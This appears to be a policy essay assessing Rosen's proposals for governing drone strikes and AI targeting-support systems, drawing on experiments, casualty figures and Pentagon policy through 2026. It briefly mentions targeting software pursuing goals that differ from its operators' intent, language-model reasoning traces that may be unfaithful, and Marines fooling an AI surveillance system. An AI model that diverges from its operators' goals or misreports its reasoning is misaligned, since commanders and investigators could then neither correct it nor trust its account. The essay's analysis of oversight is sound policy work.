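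She sees the same distraction in the campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapon systems. She told the Carnegie Council that "everyone agrees that a human should be kept in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. In Gaza people did approve the strikes, and large numbers of civilians still died. In "Unhuman Killings" she notes that the UN secretary-general called in October 2023 for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but that such a treaty probably would not cover Gospel, which is neither fully autonomous nor a weapon.

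The Iran war supports her point. Two weeks in, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, assured the public that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He said in the same statement that AI could turn work that used to take hours or days "into seconds". His assurance would be true whether an officer spent an hour on a target or five seconds. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise calls it a myth that the main risks lie in greater autonomy, and looks instead at how AI rearranges the work people do.

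But autonomy still matters, because Rosen wants decision makers to slow down and review targets more carefully, which requires a person to be there to review them. In the same interview she predicted that drones would become cheaper and increasingly autonomous, and noted that the United States, Russia and India had all opposed a new treaty. These major military powers have declined to be bound by the principle of human control, even though everyone may agree with it.

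### Whether people defer to machines

Rosen wrote in 2023 that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough, is "rampant in crisis situations such as war". The drone record offers little direct support for this claim, since the Kabul analysts were misled by their own expectations and not by a computer's output. Recent experiments on military personnel offer even less support for it.

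In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then had seven or ten seconds to classify a partly hidden plane. In most rounds, the cadet received advice after answering, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers deliberately made some of the advice wrong. They compared the results with those of 702 young people from nine countries, with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

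| AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change to the right answer on the AI's advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages are shares of all the rounds in the comparison, including those in which the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, as estimated with a statistical model. Kahn and colleagues treat the second row as evidence of algorithm aversion, an undue reluctance to take a machine's advice. That figure needs more caution, because the number of rounds is about what one would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the AI merely agreed with an answer the cadet already had right. If so, many of these people had no reason to change their answers.

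Distrusting an automated system can also get people killed. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

A second study, by Shereshevsky and two colleagues, is closer to Rosen's case. They built a replica of a real military targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially when many civilians might die. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), features that explained the system's recommendations made participants less reluctant to approve them. Shereshevsky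 reports that more detailed information eliminated the difference between the two sources, and that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. So explanations may lead people to approve more AI-recommended strikes, which is good only if the recommendations are sound.

The two studies count against Rosen's claim that people in war generally defer to machines, but they are weaker evidence about a targeting cell in wartime. Their participants made few decisions, knew they were in a study, and could not kill anyone. The advice at West Point was also wrong far more often than a useful system's would be. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate machines, so an officer used to good recommendations may check the next one less carefully.

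Institutions can also create deference in people who aren't inclined to defer. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds, compared with 4.6 percent). A commander who tells staff that a system is proven, or sets a quota that leaves no time to disagree with it, could produce the rubber-stamping Rosen fears even among unbiased staff.

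### Whether precision spares civilians

Defenders of drones start by comparing them with the alternatives. A drone crew in no danger can hold fire and keep watching, while a soldier or pilot under attack may have to shoot. A Hellfire missile also does less damage than the 500-pound bombs the jet dropped at Baghuz. Strawser's argument for a duty to use drones rests on this kind of comparison. Defenders of military AI add that software could distinguish targets better than tired people can.

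The casualty figures give the argument some support. Even by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count, civilians made up 14 to 33 percent of those killed in US strikes outside active battlefields from 2009 to 2015, if the government's figure for total deaths is right. The sociologist Yagil Levy put the civilian share at 30 to 40 percent in Israel's earlier campaigns in Gaza and above 60 percent in the first weeks of the war that began in 2023. But Gaza is crowded, urban and at war, while most of the drone strikes hit rural areas, so much of the difference may be unrelated to the weapon.

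The comparison also assumes that a precise strike replaces a cruder one. A drone strike probably saves lives if it replaces a bombing raid, but if the alternative was to do nothing, every civilian it kills is an additional death. Likewise, if AI allows three times as many strikes, the average number of civilians killed in each must fall by more than two thirds for the total to go down.

A faster campaign might still save lives if it ended the war sooner. Iran is a discouraging example, because the fighting was still going on nearly nine months after the opening strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

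Rosen accepts that AI could reduce civilian harm "in principle" but expects that it "probably won't in practice". It would reduce harm if commanders used the time it saves to pause, recheck targets, get aid to civilians and consider alternatives to force. She goes further, saying she can imagine no counterfactual in which AI saved lives in Gaza. The death toll alone can't establish that, and the claim is hard to reconcile with her admission that AI's share of the deaths is unknown. Israel might have killed fewer people without AI, or it might have dropped the same bombs based on worse information.

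Rosen is also comparing two quite different kinds of campaign. Outside the battlefields, American officials often chose drone targets one person at a time, sometimes after weeks of surveillance, and several agencies reviewed the proposals. The typical mistake was misidentifying a person. In a war like the one against Iran, planners work through thousands of headquarters, launchers and depots, many of them on lists drawn up years before. They are more likely to be mistaken about what a building is now used for, and a rule requiring weeks of surveillance for each target would make the war impossible to fight. Gaza falls between the two because Israel was also hunting tens of thousands of individual militants, so the drone campaign's trouble with identifying people applies most directly there.

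## Secrecy, review and the rules Rosen proposes

When American officials chose drone targets one at a time, lawyers, diplomats and intelligence analysts from several agencies could object before anyone fired. Rosen told the Carnegie Council that not having this process "is a complete disaster", though she said it was "not a safeguard against civilian harm" and that drones had mistakenly hit civilians countless times in spite of it.

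### The review process and its gaps

A review across agencies brings together people who know different things. Embassy staff may know who lives in a house, and an intelligence agency may have a report that contradicts the military's. The Kabul strike of August 2021 went ahead without such a review, and the CIA's warning about children reached the drone operators too late.

Secrecy limited what outsiders could learn from the process. The Pentagon publishes a yearly count of civilian deaths, while the CIA's strikes are covert. Rosen expects the Pentagon to be much more open than the CIA about AI in targeting too. A CIA strike in Kabul in July 2022 shows that a secretive agency can still be careful. Dickinson (2023) recounts in *Over-the-Horizon Drone Strikes in an Ongoing Global War* that the strike killed Al Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, on a balcony and reportedly harmed nobody else.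 Biden announced the killing himself, but officials never made its legal basis clear.

The government could also easily avoid the strike rules. Rosen listed the weaknesses of Biden's version in Just Security in October 2023. It was not binding law, the president could suspend it in secret, and it exempted strikes in defence of American units and their partners. It also did not apply in Iraq and Syria, which the government then classed as areas of active hostilities. In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Obama had secretly exempted CIA strikes in Pakistan from his own requirement that targets pose an imminent threat to Americans.

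### Casualties before and after the 2013 guidance

Obama tightened the review process for strikes in May 2013. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted about 128 strikes in Pakistan in 2010, 50 in 2012 and 27 in 2013, so most of the fall in strikes came before the new rules. It estimated that strikes killed 89 to 197 civilians in 2010, 13 to 63 in 2012 and no more than four in 2013. Civilian deaths per strike therefore fell steeply at about the time Obama tightened the rules, which fits Rosen's view that the review process was worth having.

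Pakistan is a poor test of the rules, though, because of the secret waiver and other changes at the time. Years of strikes had left Al Qaeda with fewer leaders there, American troops were leaving Afghanistan, and drone crews had more experience.

Civilian deaths per strike also fell in the official figures. The Director of National Intelligence reported 64 to 116 civilian deaths in 473 strikes outside active battlefields from 2009 to 2015, or one for every four to seven strikes, and one death in 53 strikes in 2016. This comparison depends on the government's narrow definition of a civilian.

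Mitt Regan, a law professor, combined strike data with interviews and Al Qaeda correspondence in his book *Drone Strike*. According to Dickinson, he found that drones had helped reduce civilian casualties but that the United States had not met its own standard of "near certainty" that no civilian would die. The process probably saved some lives, but the figures are not enough to separate its effect from that of other changes.

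### Strikes that officials cannot explain

Rosen's main claim about AI, which she made to the Carnegie Council, is that the lack of transparency will affect policymakers and the people responsible for oversight as well as the public. With the drone program, secrecy kept the public from knowing why a drone had killed someone, but officials with the right clearances could in principle find out.

She gives two causes. One is poor explainability, meaning that people cannot establish why a system produced a given output. The other is bureaucratic. Each agency is building its own classified tools, with data and assumptions it does not share, and a finished intelligence report may draw on several of them, so errors can accumulate. For example, if four systems handle a piece of intelligence in turn, each with an independent 5 percent chance of error, and nobody catches the errors, the result will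 be error-free only 81 percent of the time.

Rosen overstated the problem when she wrote in 2023 that it would be "impossible" for officials to explain why someone had been killed by mistake. After the Kabul strike, the inspector general could ask the people involved what they had seen and believed. An investigator could do much the same after an AI-assisted strike if the software had kept a record of its data, its version and what it showed the operator. At the Iranian school in Minab, the reported fault was old information, which an investigator could find without understanding a neural network.

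Officials created the barrier between agencies and could remove it by ordering their agencies to share records with investigators. It is harder to find out why a model scored one man higher than his neighbour. Without that explanation, nobody knows how many other people the model has flagged for the same bad reason.

### Three sets of proposals

Rosen has proposed rules three times, first for drones, then for drones with AI, and most recently for AI decision-support systems.

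| | February 2021 | October 2023 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before a strike** | An assessment of every operation | Two people for all drone operations; minutes at most between approval and attack | Human review of each AI-generated target at each stage |
| **After a strike** | A second assessment; a White House official to reconcile casualty figures | | A named person accountable for each engagement; auditable records |
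| **Checks on the software** | | Regular audits, briefed to Congress and published in redacted form | Legal reviews of the software as a means or method of warfare |
| **Form of the rules** | Written into law | A policy for the whole government | A revised Pentagon directive |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the last set of proposals in their memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. They warn that enemy tampering, corrupt data or goals that differ from the operators' intent could lead such software to misidentify targets, underestimate civilian harm or recommend escalation. The evidence they cite comes from experiments, not war. They ask for more testing, stricter purchasing standards and better training.

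Her proposals have become more technical and rely less on public disclosure. In 2021 she wanted someone to compare the government's casualty figures with those of outside groups. The 2026 memo does not ask the Pentagon to publish anything. She also wrote in 2021 that standards for lethal action should not rest solely on executive orders, which a president can override. The memo would put its main safeguards in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The defence secretary can rewrite that directive, and it does not bind the CIA.

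### The people who approve a strike

Rosen took the two-person rule from the Cold War, when at least two authorised people had to be present whenever anyone repaired, moved or used a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon does not appear to have adopted it for drones or AI, and it would probably achieve little. The rule protects against one careless or malicious person, but the whole team behind the Kabul strike shared the same mistaken belief. A second reviewer helps most when they have separate information or the job of arguing against the choice of target.

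Her time limit addresses the danger that circumstances will change between approval and strike. A man on a list may be alone when an officer approves the strike and surrounded by children when a drone finds him days later. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to finish an attack within the time and area that commanders intend, but it sets no limit in minutes. Such a limit would be hard to keep where an enemy jams radio signals. Steckler (2026) explains in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, which is a large part of the appeal of drones that make their own decisions.

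The Pentagon wants many more of them. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes together. An internal memo calls for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

No published rule yet requires a named person to answer for each engagement involving AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, makes commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command". But that passage concerns free speech, surveillance and the privacy of Americans, and the memorandum mentions harm to civilians in war only in its introduction, as something AI can reduce. Naming one person would keep responsibility from being spread across many people, but it would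 not guarantee consequences. Investigators of the Baghuz strike, for example, knew who had ordered it and found that he had acted reasonably on bad information.

### Reviewing every target

Human review of each AI-generated target is the most demanding of Rosen's proposals. Steckler reports that, according to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, image-recognition software raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude to the Maven Smart System raised it to 5,000. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets at each of three stages, they would need 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 people working eight-hour shifts, which would use up much of the labour that the software saves.

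The usual objection is that the United States cannot do this in a race with China. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which treats "the risks of not moving fast enough" as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that AI will not do what its operators intend. The strategy also set up a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless they are set by statute. A safeguard found only in a Pentagon directive could therefore be at risk, which supports Rosen's earlier preference for legislation.

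The objection is strongest in a large war, when missile launchers may move within minutes. A commander defending ships from incoming missiles could not send each target through three unhurried reviews, and the memo makes no exception for this. The memo would be more workable if it varied the review with the target, so that an apartment block got more scrutiny than a missile in flight.

Speed is a much weaker argument against work done before the fighting starts. Testing and legal review take up no time in battle, and software can keep records automatically. Kane and Chaudhry argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that testing would speed adoption, because soldiers avoid systems they do not trust. They cite the Patriot air defence batteries that shot down a British jet and an American one in 2003, killing three aircrew. The operators had learned to trust a largely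 automatic system and had no way to question it when its assumptions failed. Steckler, who wants the military to adopt AI faster, also concludes that the Pentagon should modernise testing and oversight rather than eliminate them.

### Records, audits and casualty figures

The assessments that Rosen wanted in 2021 exist only in part. Military doctrine already calls for an estimate of civilian harm before a strike, and the Pentagon still reports civilian deaths every year. There is no sign that any administration created the White House post to reconcile casualty figures. Such a post would fit badly with the present system because strikes no longer need White House approval.

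The Pentagon's capacity for this work is in doubt. After the strikes in Kabul and Baghuz, Lloyd Austin, Biden's defence secretary, set up a programme to reduce civilian harm, which included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past mistakes and advise commanders. American newspapers reported in March 2025 that the Pentagon planned to close the centre and a related policy office. Congress had established the centre by law, so Hegseth could not legally abolish it on his own, but a legal mandate does not guarantee enough staff or money. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had anyone dedicated to civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

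Progress on AI audits has also been slow. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 provided for a team to evaluate AI models, a testing sandbox and a body to assign responsibility for oversight. Kane and Chaudhry report that by August 2026 all three deadlines had passed and none of these existed. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. Kane and Chaudhry add that nobody inside or outside the Maven programme can say how many of its identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.

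The most promising provisions are in the Senate's draft of the act for fiscal year 2027. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and put the directive's existing review process into law. The bill has Republican support in committee, partly because it endorses autonomous weapons and directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, though the House Armed Services Committee included its own programme for reporting AI incidents. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

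Keeping such records is partly a technical problem. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve the reasoning that language models write out before answering. This would not help with image-recognition software, which writes no reasoning, and a language model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. To account for this, the memo suggests that the Pentagon buy systems whose reasoning traces are "faithful" and whose makers state the limits of what people can interpret.

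Another objection to publishing audits is that an adversary could use them. If an audit revealed that a system missed vehicles under a certain kind of netting, an enemy could hide its vehicles under that netting. Steckler notes that US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance system. Rosen accepts that openness can help rivals, since she wrote in March 2026 that the public quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic had given them an "intelligence dividend". In 2023 she proposed briefing congressional leaders in full and giving the public a redacted version. This would work well for overall error rates and civilian deaths, which reveal little about how to deceive a system. But officials would decide what to redact, and their record is not encouraging. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refused to discuss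 any particular system when asked that year which weapons had gone through review under Directive 3000.09.

### Public rules and company contracts

Rosen's request for a government-wide policy was nearly met in October 2024, when Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. Its accompanying framework prohibited some uses and required agencies, including intelligence agencies, to manage the risks of others. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded it. The White House ordered a replacement policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, along with a classified annex and an update to Directive 3000.09. The 90 days ended on September 3, but there was no sign of a published update to the directive by early December.

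The update could still cover decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways want. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues similarly, from a more military point of view, that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven process from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, its lawyers would have a clearer reason to review targeting software as they review a new missile. But in his memorandum Trump blames "undue bureaucracy" for slowing AI adoption, so the new directive may well contain fewer checks.

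Without public rules, some limits on military AI have come from the companies that make it. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and insisted on banning its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon used a law meant for foreign threats to designate the company a supply chain risk, and it made an agreement with OpenAI. Rosen argued that contracts are "not a substitute for governance frameworks". The companies had negotiated in private, without oversight from Congress, and the terms could change with the supplier.

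Later events have largely supported her view. Kane and Chaudhry report that on May 1 the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Under the June memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, including the policy that no supplier may be able to block the government's use of a system. Waivers can last up to a year.

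Anthropic's two prohibitions also did not cover the uses that worry Rosen most. During the dispute, the military reportedly used Claude in Iran as part of a decision-support system in which people approved the strikes. Even if the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms, software could still have ranked thousands of targets a day for officers with little time to check them.

### Whether better rules prolong the practice

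Some critics of the drone campaign think that improving its procedures doesn't address the main problem. Dickinson argues that drones let presidents tell voters a war is over while still claiming wartime powers abroad. Justice Department lawyers have held that an operation of limited "nature, scope, and duration" is not a war that needs approval from Congress. A campaign that puts no American crews at risk meets that test more easily. Dickinson has also suggested that governments sometimes adopt standards like "near certainty" to smooth over disagreements with other countries about which law applies. Stricter rules could then make the claim to wartime powers easier to defend. She wants the United States to rely less on the law of war.

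Rosen largely agreed with this objection in 2021. She wrote in Just Security that transparency was "not a panacea for ending perpetual warfare", and asked Biden to pause most strikes, replace the 2001 authorization for the use of military force and drop the category of areas of active hostilities. The objection therefore does little to weaken her first set of proposals.

It applies much more directly to the 2026 memo, which is about making targeting software reliable and holding its users to account. A military could adopt all of the memo's recommendations and still fight as many wars. Rosen would presumably defend the memo on practical grounds. She told the Carnegie Council in 2024 that AI was "clearly not going to be banned", and a rule requiring someone to check a target can protect people in a war that Congress has failed to prevent.
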